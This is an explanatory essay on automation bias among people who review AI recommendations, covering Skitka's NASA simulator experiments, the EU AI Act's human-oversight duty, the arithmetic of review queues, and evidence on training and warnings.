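# Training and warnings against automation bias in high-volume review

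## Automation bias and the work of reviewing machine recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It matters in any workplace where a machine proposes decisions and a person approves them.

In a benefits office, for example, an AI system reads every application in the queue, recommends granting or refusing the benefit, and gives a one-line reason. A caseworker clicks to accept or reject each recommendation. A hundred applications arrive in an eight-hour shift, which leaves just under five minutes for each, and about ninety of the recommendations are right. Each recommendation comes with a folder of payslips and tenancy agreements. Verification means opening that folder and comparing its contents with the recommendation before accepting it. Review throughput is the number of recommendations the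 caseworker must decide on in a given time.

A caseworker who follows a wrong recommendation makes a commission error. For example, the system might recommend refusal because the applicant earns too much, and the caseworker might accept even though a payslip in the folder puts the income below the limit. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a forged tenancy agreement in an application. The psychologist Linda Skitka used both terms in a series of experiments for NASA. In *Automation*, the final report on that work, she writes that people may make commission errors either by acting without checking the other information available to them or by acting despite information that contradicts the machine.

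A complacent reviewer checks an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A caseworker who opens no folders all morning is complacent even if every recommendation that morning was right, because one in ten is usually wrong and a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Opening no folders might be sensible if the system made only one trivial error in ten thousand recommendations. Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, described them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

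Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe what a person did without specifying the cause. For example, a caseworker who reads every payslip but misunderstands the income rules may accept a wrong refusal without automation bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions a low opinion of the system and confidence in one's ability to decide without it as causes of under-reliance.

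### Judging a remedy on right and wrong advice

A warning that makes people reject more recommendations will almost automatically reduce over-reliance, but it may also make their decisions worse. The table compares five imaginary caseworkers who all receive the same 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. Every case is a choice between granting and refusing, so rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right decision.

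| Caseworker | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Right advice rejected (of 90) | Agreement with the AI (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects nine at random | 9 | 8 | 91 | 83 |
| Suspicious throughout | 3 | 18 | 75 | 79 |
| Tells right from wrong fairly well | 3 | 2 | 91 | 95 |

The caseworker who rejects everything shows no over-reliance but is useless. The suspicious caseworker is a more realistic worry. This caseworker would get the same score as the discerning one in the last row if an experiment counted only how often caseworkers accepted wrong advice. Yet the suspicious caseworker makes 21 mistakes, compared with 5 for the discerning one and 10 for someone who accepts everything without reading it.

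Compared with accepting everything, the suspicious caseworker catches seven more wrong recommendations but overturns 18 right ones. Suspicion is still worthwhile, but only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.6 times (18 divided by 7) as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true in a hospital, where the first mistake might be a missed tumour and the second a needless further test. Readers can make this calculation only if an experiment reports both how many wrong recommendations were caught and how many right ones were overturned.

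Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" only for what the last caseworker does, which is to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They also warn against measuring appropriate reliance by agreement with the AI. The table shows why, since the random rejecter and the discerning caseworker both agree with the system 91 times.

### How studies measure the bias

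Nobody in a working benefits office has a list of the wrong recommendations, which is why the office needs a caseworker to look for them. Experimenters plant errors so that they know which recommendations are wrong, and one of Skitka's experiments is a good model of this method.

Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and they pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events over eight trials, the aid stayed silent on six, each a chance for an omission error. On six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, each a chance for a commission error. Skitka had told the participants that the aid could fail and that the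 instruments were always accurate, so following the aid against the instruments was plainly a mistake.

The other participants worked without the aid. This control group made it possible to isolate the aid's effect, because people also miss things for other reasons, such as boredom and difficulty. The aid made participants worse at catching the events it missed. On the six such events, for which neither group received a prompt, participants with the aid missed 2.44 on average and participants without it missed 0.18. But the aid improved performance overall. Across all 100 events, the aided group responded correctly to 88.67 on average, against 83.68 for the unaided group.

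Skitka had no such comparison for commission errors, because people who receive no directives cannot follow a wrong one. Studies of advice on whole cases can make one. If unaided caseworkers decide the same applications, some will reach the wrong answer by themselves, and only the excess errors in the aided group can be attributed to the advice. Another approach is to have each participant record an answer before seeing the advice and then make a final decision, so that the experimenter can see who abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis found designs with successive steps like this in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. But recording an answer first may itself change how people treat the advice, which is why designers have also used it as a remedy for automation bias.

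Some experimenters also log what people open before they decide. A log shows when people accepted a recommendation without checking it, even if the recommendation was right, so it comes closer to measuring complacency than an error count does. But it does not show whether people took in what they opened. People sometimes open a document that contradicts a recommendation and accept the recommendation anyway, a failure called looking without seeing.

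Questionnaires about trust are a weak substitute for any of these, because trust is an attitude and people can rely heavily on a system they do not much trust. Skitka's participants underrated the aid, thinking it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent, but they still missed events when it was silent.

This literature provides limited evidence about professional reviewers. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. It is hard to guess whether a caseworker in the third year of the job would be more or less prone to automation bias than a student who spends an hour on unfamiliar cases, because the caseworker knows the rules better but has also seen the system be right several thousand times.

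### Four remedies and a legal duty

Organisations that want reviewers to catch more errors usually use one of four remedies. Training teaches reviewers, before they start work or at intervals afterwards, how the system fails and how to check it. Warnings remind them, at the start of a session or beside each recommendation, that the system can be wrong. Confidence displays use a number, colour or phrase to show how likely each recommendation is to be right. Prompts to think first, which researchers call cognitive forcing, prevent reviewers from accepting a recommendation until they have done some work, such as recording an answer.

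All four leave the reviewer in place and try to change how the reviewer behaves, which makes them attractive to lawmakers who want a human in charge of consequential decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and public services. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 4(b) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the paragraph calls "automation bias". This applies in particular to systems that give information or recommendations for decisions people will take, such as those in the caseworker's queue. Other points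 of the same paragraph require that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or reverse it.

This definition is looser than the one psychologists use, because it treats over-reliance and automation bias as the same thing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University, does the same. If any acceptance of wrong advice counts as automation bias, then better knowledge of the income rules would cure it.

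The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it along with the other requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported that the date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists both start dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, such as the one in the benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on staff training. Providers and deployers (the organisations that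 use the systems) must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Their main criticism is that Article 14 places the awareness duty on the provider, when it should fall at least partly on the deployer. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many applications a caseworker must clear in a shift. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading the two articles together, so that deployers share the awareness duty as far as they control the causes of the bias.

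They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by telling overseers that the bias exists. In their reading, this would not satisfy the requirement that oversight be effective, and a measure should count only if it reduces the bias. That would be difficult to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves bias, since the reviewer might have made it anyway, and many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare them with. They suggest that experts could instead examine the conditions of review, for instance the time stamps on decisions. In trying to comply, a provider might also design a system that makes overseers doubt its output so much that they reject good recommendations, like the suspicious caseworker in the table.

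The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) leaves largely open whether awareness of automation bias changes behaviour. It defines the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The report concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, including those used in medical diagnostics, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

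In one experiment, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions presented as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they held favourable attitudes toward AI. The finding on effort is directly relevant to reviewers with long queues. Some participants may have noticed an error and let it stand to save themselves work, and a warning would do little to change that. This complicates the usual picture of automation bias as a failure to notice errors.

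Bengio and colleagues list helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a potential mitigation, and they report research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted common mental shortcuts. Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in 2010, writing that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They took this position because they thought the bias depends on how people divide their attention. The experiments collected by Raees and Papangelis don't clearly support either position, since the interventions tested improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

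## How limited attention could defeat training and warnings

A course on automation bias can teach caseworkers that some of the system's recommendations are wrong, but it does not give them more time to go through a folder or make it easier to concentrate on a payslip while the telephone is ringing. Their cognitive load, the demand that all current tasks together place on attention and working memory, is as high after the course as before it. This is the main reason to expect training and warnings to fail when reviewers are busy.

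### The attentional account

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The caseworker in the benefits office might also have to answer calls, write to applicants and deal with emergencies. None of that gets done unless the caseworker does it, whereas each recommendation is a plausible answer already on the screen.

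The caseworker also comes to trust a reliable system. After several hundred correct recommendations, they expect the next one to be correct, and it usually is. Their attention then drifts towards work that seems to need it more, and they open fewer folders or only skim them. This can happen without any decision to stop checking.

The drift becomes a habit because skipping a check rarely does harm. If nine recommendations in ten are right, only about one skipped check in ten can let an error through. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a feedback loop in which good advice raises trust and trust reduces checking. If nothing goes wrong, the saved effort rewards the person for not checking, and they check even less. The researchers compare this to what others call learned carelessness.

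The loop can also reverse, because someone who notices a failure trusts the system less and checks more. Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success. But this only happens if the person finds out about the failure. In their simulator, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, whereas a benefits office has no such light. A wrongly refused applicant may appeal months later to somebody else, or give up, and people who wrongly receive a benefit rarely complain. A caseworker could therefore make the same mistake for years without learning of it.

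When a shortcut causes no harm, people can quickly change their behaviour, even without a machine advising them. *Complacency*, a blog post by the consultancy Aerossurance, recounts a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site without first having the line closed to trains. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part. They presumably already knew that trains are dangerous and did not need a course to learn it.

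On this account, training can correct a false belief about the system, and a warning can make checking a higher priority for a while. But the caseworker still has other tasks to do, and has still taken many shortcuts without harm. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Their account does not obviously predict this. Practice makes the work easier, which should free some attention for checking, but it also gives people more experience of the system being right, and either effect could be larger.

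### Causes that do not require a busy reviewer

Psychologists have proposed other causes of automation bias, some of which would operate even when the workload is light. One is least effort, the tendency to take the easiest route to a decision that seems good enough. The effect of extra effort in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s labelling experiment fits this explanation well. Extra time would help a caseworker who is too overloaded to check every folder, but it might make no difference to one who could check them all and doesn't, to save effort.

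Another possible cause is the system's perceived authority. A caseworker who sees a payslip that contradicts the recommendation may assume that the system has applied an income rule the caseworker has forgotten. A warning is more likely to work in this case, because the problem is a belief about the system, which evidence of its mistakes could change.

People also sometimes put less work into a task when they share it with others, and they may do the same when they share it with a machine. The caseworker might assume, for example, that the system has read the payslips. Making the caseworker answer personally for each decision could counteract this, provided that the caseworker has enough time to check.

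These explanations are compatible. Someone who is short of time has more reason to save effort, and thinking the system is an expert makes that easier to justify. It is therefore hard to infer the cause from an error count alone.

### Three routes to a commission error

Suppose again that the system wrongly recommends refusing an application on the grounds that the applicant earns too much. The caseworker might accept the recommendation without opening the payslip, or open it but fail to take in the figure. They might also read the figure, realise that it is below the limit, and accept the refusal anyway. Manzey and colleagues distinguished these three kinds of error by logging what people opened and asking what they had seen, and found all three in their experiments.

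Limited attention is a good explanation for why caseworkers don't check the system's output, or look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. It doesn't explain well why they would discount a contradiction they had noticed, since noticing it took attention. The system's perceived authority seems a more likely cause of that.

A general warning to check the documents is aimed at people who don't open them, and it does little for a caseworker who opens every payslip without reading it. A specific warning might help more, because a caseworker who is told that the system often mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay knows where to look and what to look for. Being told that the system makes mistakes could also give someone the confidence to believe a payslip over the system's recommendation.

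Training could in principle address all three routes. It can teach reviewers which documents matter, give them practice finding planted errors, and establish that the documents take precedence over the recommendation. But these effects may not last once reviewers return to a full queue.

Displaying the system's confidence could help the caseworker focus checks on doubtful recommendations, and a low figure might also make the caseworker read a payslip more carefully once it is open. But a high figure beside a wrong recommendation could make the caseworker more likely to leave the folder closed, skim it, or decide that the payslip must be misleading.

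Cognitive forcing most directly addresses looking without seeing. If caseworkers have to enter the applicant's monthly income before the recommendation appears, opening the payslip is not enough. It also addresses not checking, as long as caseworkers don't type in a guess. It is less certain to stop them from deferring to the system afterwards, although having written down an answer may make it easier to defend. However, it takes time on every application, including the great majority where the recommendation is right.

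### The arithmetic of a full queue

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, states that reviewers can carefully check every output that needs review only while V × L ≤ C. V is the number of those outputs in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits office raises its quota from 100 applications in an eight-hour shift to 480, or 60 an hour. The system has improved, so only 2% of its recommendations are wrong. A full check takes four minutes. The caseworker had 4.8 minutes for each application under the old quota and could check them all, but fully checking 480 would take 32 hours.

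In an hour, the caseworker has time to fully check at most 15 applications, or 25% of the total, even if accepting the other 45 takes no time. If each acceptance takes ten seconds, the caseworker has time for only about 13 full checks.

Over the shift, an average of 9.6 recommendations are wrong. If the caseworker chooses at random which quarter to check, 2.4 of the errors will be among the checked applications. A check that detects 90% of the errors it covers will then catch about 2.2. The general formula is:

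Share of errors caught = share of errors among the checked items × share detected when checked

The table applies it to several ways of spending the same eight hours. It leaves out the time needed to accept unchecked items and assumes that checking never leads the caseworker to overturn a correct recommendation.

| How the caseworker checks | Errors among checked items | Detected when checked | Errors caught (of 9.6) |
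|---|---|---|---|
| A random quarter, four minutes each | 25% | 90% | 2.2 |
| The same, with perfect detection | 25% | 100% | 2.4 |
| A quarter chosen for likely errors | 60% | 90% | 5.2 |
| A random half, two minutes each, with equally good detection | 50% | 90% | 4.3 |
| Every item, one minute each | 100% | 44% | 4.2 |

A course that made the caseworker a flawless checker would help them catch only about one more error every four shifts. Choosing the right applications to check would more than double the number of errors they catch. This requires some clue to where the errors are, such as a confidence display that is accurate enough to be useful or training in the kinds of case the system gets wrong. Faster checks would also help if they were equally good, and highlighting the relevant line of the payslip might make that possible.

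The last row depends on how quickly checking yields results. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a human team that reviews AI output while other work waits. They assume diminishing returns, with the chance that an error remains after r hours of review given by

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of an error before any review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review would remove, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. If p∞ is zero and four minutes of checking catches 90% of errors, the formula implies that one minute catches 44%. A one-minute look at everything would then catch nearly twice as many errors as a four-minute check of a random quarter. But depending on how the office arranges its documents, it might take a minute just to find the right payslip, and the one-minute look would then catch almost nothing.

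A warning could still work despite a heavy workload if the caseworker is checking fewer applications than time allows. By the same arithmetic, a caseworker who fully checks only 5% of applications catches about 0.4 errors a shift, and a warning that raised this to 25% would increase the number caught fivefold. After that, further warnings could make the caseworker choose better which applications to check, check faster, or feel guilty, but they could not produce more full checks without slowing the queue. An experiment that finds a warning effective among people with time to spare therefore doesn't show that it would help people who have none.

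Both parts of the formula may fall together as the workload rises. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI auditors reviewed other AI agents' decisions. Under load, the auditors reached far fewer cases, but the quality of their reviews barely changed. Putting the riskiest cases first reduced the share of biased decisions they missed from 43.8% to 20.8%. This difference is in the direction the formula predicts, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Human reviewers are less likely to maintain their quality when hurried. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that patent examiners who get fewer hours for each application search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less often valid.

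### When checking less is reasonable

A caseworker with 480 applications who checks a random quarter of them will miss about seven errors a shift, even when working at full capacity. It would be unfair to call this complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone with several things to watch will miss some signals even with the best possible strategy, so a missed signal does not prove complacency. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they object that the word "complacency" blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

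Checking a reliable system only rarely can also be sensible. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute of checking delays everything else in the queue, so checking causes more total delay as work piles up. The best response is to examine only the riskier outputs and spend less time on each. Although nobody in the model has a bias, the reviewer checks less when the team is under most strain because that minimises the team's total costs.

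*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that when gathering information takes effort, people with AI advice may gather less of it themselves and make worse decisions, even though their behaviour is optimal once the saved effort is counted as a benefit. A fall in checking under pressure is therefore as consistent with people reasonably saving effort as it is with the attentional account.

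A break-even calculation can show whether checking is worthwhile. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could check a draft with nine lookups. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work, and an error that escaped counted as a loss of 10 hours. Checking everything would take 27 minutes and could avoid a loss of 600 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked more when told that the error rate was higher. The same calculation applies to human reviewers, though the experiment is not evidence of how they behave.

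When the caseworker with the long queue spends four minutes checking a randomly chosen application, the chance of catching an error is 1.8% (a 2% error rate times a 90% chance that the check catches the error). Catching one error therefore takes about 222 minutes of checking on average. Checking is worthwhile if a wrong decision does more harm than losing that time. A wrong refusal that leaves someone unable to pay the rent surely does, but a small underpayment that the office will correct next month probably does not. With a 10% error rate, catching one error would take about 44 minutes, so checking would be worthwhile for less harmful errors too.

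Researchers can answer Moray and Inagaki's objection by accepting it and measuring complacency against a normative rate of checking, the rate a person ought to keep up given the errors, the stakes and the other work. This rate is hard to set, and researchers have set it in quite different ways.

Manzey and colleagues listed the steps needed to verify each diagnosis made by an automated aid in a simulated life-support system. The simplest faults required two instrument readings, the moderately complex ones three or four, and the hardest two readings and two test interventions in the system. The study counted participants as more complacent the fewer of these steps they completed before accepting the diagnosis. This standard is clear and suits a task where people have time to verify every diagnosis. In the benefits office, where the queue is too long for that, it would classify every caseworker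 as complacent.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) took competing tasks into account in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation with three equally important jobs: watching automated engine gauges, steering with a joystick, and managing fuel. From pilot tests, they estimated how performance on each job suffered when people looked at it less often. They then calculated how to divide looking time among the jobs to minimise the combined loss.

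The best strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, and this was almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions. This was because the model scored the percentage of failures missed, so missing both failures in a ten-minute block with the reliable system counted as heavily as missing all seven with the unreliable one. If the score had depended on the number of failures missed, the reliable system would have needed less frequent checks. The number missed seems a better measure for a benefits office, where each wrong refusal harms a different person.

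Bagheri and Jamieson found that, by their standard, participants with consistently reliable automation looked at the gauges too rarely. But after the first half hour, participants looked more efficiently and moved closer to the optimum. The researchers took this as evidence against complacency, which should grow as people get used to a reliable system.

A normative rate also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI and then decide how hard to check the result. The value of a check to the worker is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the check reveals the error, times what the worker gains from correcting it, minus the effort of checking. In the paper's illustrative example, the gap between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to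 the institution, and only 30% of the worker's effort falls on the institution. The worker may therefore check less than the institution would like without making a mistake. Neither calculation includes harm to an applicant, such as unpaid rent, unless the office decides to count it.

In this model, a slight change in a worker's ability to find errors can shift the best choice from checking to not checking at all. Better checking skills can even lower the quality of some workers' output by making it more attractive to hand over tasks the workers should have kept. That result matters less in an office where the system reads every application anyway.

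If under-checking is rational for the worker, a warning about bias addresses the wrong problem. The worker already knows that the system makes mistakes and has decided that looking for them isn't worth the effort. A lower quota or a greater personal stake in the outcome would address that decision more directly, though Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives does not always benefit the institution.

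### Predictions that could prove the account wrong

The most important prediction of the limited-attention explanation is that a warning should prevent a smaller share of errors at 60 applications an hour than at 12. Testing this requires warned and unwarned groups at both speeds. If the warning works equally well at both, limited attention is not what makes warnings fail. An experiment with only busy reviewers can't test the explanation, because a warning that fails at 60 applications an hour might also fail at 12.

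Reviewers should also accept fewer wrong recommendations, even without a warning, when they have fewer applications, no telephone to answer, or documents that are quicker to check. If they accept just as many, least effort or the system's perceived authority becomes a better explanation than limited attention. An experiment should ideally vary the time limit separately from the number of competing tasks, since a person can have plenty of time and still be distracted.

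The account also predicts that in most logged wrong acceptances, the reviewer never opened the document or viewed it too briefly to absorb it. If most reviewers who accept wrong advice can correctly report the figure that contradicts it, they had enough attention and something else caused the error.

If limited attention is the cause, checking should decline over a long run of correct recommendations and recover after a failure that the reviewer notices. Manzey and colleagues' results count somewhat against this, because the most necessary checks did not decline during their sessions. But those sessions lasted hours, and a caseworker may use the same system for years.

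Limited attention is harder to separate from rational economising, since both predict less checking under load. One possible test is to raise the penalty for errors while leaving the workload unchanged. People who skip checks because they judge them not worth the effort should start making them, while people whose attention drifts without their noticing should improve less. Cases where people look at information without taking it in may be even more informative. A caseworker who is economising has little reason to open a payslip and not read it, because that takes time and reveals nothing, unless a manager is counting how many folders the caseworker opens.

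## Simulator experiments on training and instructions

Skitka's first experiment for NASA is good evidence that telling people a machine can be wrong is not enough alone to stop them from following its wrong advice. She had warned the 40 students who flew with the automated aid that it could fail, and in a questionnaire afterwards all of them recalled that the instruments were always accurate. Three called the aid completely reliable, but even they gave estimates above zero for how often it had failed.

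The students still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The directives would have been easy to check, since the gauges and the map were on the same screen.

Students with the aid also missed far more of the unannounced events than students without one. They did not steer significantly better, however, and they rated the experiment as equally difficult. Steering was the obvious other task for their attention, since it ran throughout each flight, so these results give little support to the attentional account's suggestion that people move the attention they save on the gauges to other tasks. The steering scores may have varied too much to reveal a small improvement, or the students' attention may have gone to nothing useful.

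Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. The correlation was 0.66 for commission errors and 0.44 for omission errors. This fits the idea that people put less effort into a task they share with a machine. However, the students reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been making excuses for their errors.

Skitka's report is inconsistent on whether a low opinion of the aid protected people from errors. In its table of correlations, students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer errors, but the text gives the opposite conclusion.

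### A lesson about automation bias

Skitka's second experiment tested whether better instructions would help. In the same simulator, 144 students completed four flights. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, making 96 crews in total. All the students heard the same warning that the aid could fail.

Skitka told one group of students that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another that they must check every directive. A third group also had to check every directive, and received a lesson on automation bias. The lesson explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids and described omission and commission errors. It also taught the students to avoid both by watching the instruments even when the aid gave no directive and by verifying the directives it did give.

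| Instructions | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Must verify, plus the lesson | 2.59 | 43% |

The first group's figure is very close to the 3.92 from the earlier experiment, so the high error rate was probably not due to chance. The group that had the lesson followed about a third fewer wrong directives than the first group. If caseworkers responded the same way and received ten wrong recommendations a shift, they would accept about 4.3 of them instead of 6.4. That would be a good result for a short talk, but about four applicants a shift would still get the wrong decision.

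Skitka concluded that the order to verify had not reduced commission errors. Many offices have a similar rule requiring staff to check every recommendation before approving it. In the simulator, nobody enforced the order, and the students faced no consequences for ignoring it. A rule that managers audit might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

The lesson's advantage over the plain order to verify is less certain than Skitka's report suggests. She reports a value of 12.80 for the F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. But her averages and standard deviations imply an F of only about 3.8, assuming 32 crews in each group. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern (p ≈ 0.03), and the lesson group would still have done significantly better than the group that could verify. But the difference between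 the lesson group and the group ordered to verify would no longer be significant, although Skitka reports that it was. The safest reading is that the order and the lesson together reduced commission errors, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Part of the effect may also come from the experimental setting. Students who have just heard a lecture about commission errors can easily guess that the experimenter has planted some, and may then look for errors harder than a caseworker would during routine work.

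Skitka does not report how many correct directives each group ignored, so the lesson could have made participants suspicious of all directives. That seems unlikely in this simulator, because participants could check a directive by glancing at an accurate gauge. It would be a bigger concern in a benefits office, where documents can be ambiguous and a nervous caseworker might overturn a correct recommendation.

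The lesson did not reduce omission errors, although it explained how to avoid them. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and no version of the instructions made a significant difference. One possible reason is that a directive reminds people of what they have learned, and unannounced events come without one. Students could avoid commission errors by making a quick check each time a directive appeared, but to avoid omission errors they had to keep watching four gauges and a map while steering. On the attentional account, good intentions should help more with quick checks than with constant monitoring. But omission errors were also rarer to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

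A caseworker who has had such a lesson might therefore open the payslips when the system recommends refusal for high income, but still miss a forged tenancy agreement that the system did not flag.

Published sources disagree about which errors training reduced. Kathleen Mosier, who led the NASA research with Skitka, stated with colleagues in a 1998 conference abstract that training reduced omission errors. Skitka's full report gives the opposite result and includes the averages and statistical test for commission errors. The abstract of the later journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), also reports that training reduced "commission, but not omission, errors". The 1998 abstract therefore seems to be mistaken.

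Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, and this had no effect on either kind of error. The word appeared whether the directive was right or wrong, so it did not help the students tell which ones to check.

### Pairs, pilots and practice

Offices sometimes add a second reviewer instead of training the first. This may help, because two people have twice as many chances to notice a problem and people often work harder when others are present. It may also backfire, because people tend to make less effort when others share the task. In an experiment Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

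In her own experiment, both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments. One flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons, while the other had 75 multiplication problems to solve, to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students who worked alone. This is discouraging for an office that wants two busy people to approve each decision. It is weaker evidence about a second reviewer with no other duties, or one who decides each case without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

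Mosier and colleagues followed up the student research with 48 airline pilots in 2001 and found no effect of training. The study was too small to show that training works on students but fails on professionals. Skitka describes the pilots' simulation as using only two-person crews, so the 48 pilots provided 24 independent results. If half of the crews received training, and it helped them as much as the lesson helped the students, relative to the spread of scores, an experiment of that size would detect the benefit only about two times in five. The chances would be lower with more than two groups to compare.

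The difference may also be real. Pilots already know to cross-check their instruments, so a lesson might add little. They have also spent years with automation that is usually right, and a lesson may do little to offset that experience.

Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to respond to ice forming on the wings or the tail. Pilots made considerably more correct decisions when the automated aid was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than without it, mainly because they followed its recommendation even though they could feel that the aircraft was behaving differently. The harm was greater with an aid that recommended a response than with one that only identified where the ice was.

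Extra practice doesn't seem to be a substitute for training. Researchers have found that an additional hour of practice did not help, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches a similar conclusion about simple practice.

### Experiencing failures during training

Experiencing a failure during practice may change people's behaviour more than hearing that one is possible. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two in Berlin in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, a version of which Manzey and colleagues also used in later experiments. When a part broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a series of actions. Participants checked the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They also had to record one reading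 every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable moments.

The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following the instructions. They spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid and then worked with it for 100 minutes.

During training, the researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid then detected and correctly diagnosed all ten training faults. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. To make sure these students noticed both failures, the researchers asked them to record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

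In the main session, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults and raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned about failures, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, by which time the groups were almost level, at 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure in the main session what the second group had learned in training. Training meant that the second group did not have to miss a fault to learn this, and in a benefits office a missed fault would harm a real person.

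Training might matter more in an office than in the simulator. A fault the students overlooked pushed the life-support system into an extremely critical state, which was presumably hard to ignore. Caseworkers rarely learn of their mistakes, so they might never catch up without training. They would need someone to plant forgeries in a practice queue and tell them afterwards which ones they missed.

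The last fault of the session tested for commission errors. The aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students started the repair it recommended, with almost the same proportion in both groups. Experience of missed alarms had made students check the system more often when the aid raised no alarm, but it had not made them more careful with the aid's diagnoses. In both groups, students looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

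The Berlin group had already run the reverse experiment, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Bahner and colleagues report that students who experienced these failures later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told about failures, but did not check the system more often when the aid showed no fault. The table compares each kind of experience with a warning alone.

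| Failure experienced in training | Checks while the aid is silent | Checks on the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | More | No difference |
| Wrong diagnoses | No difference | More |

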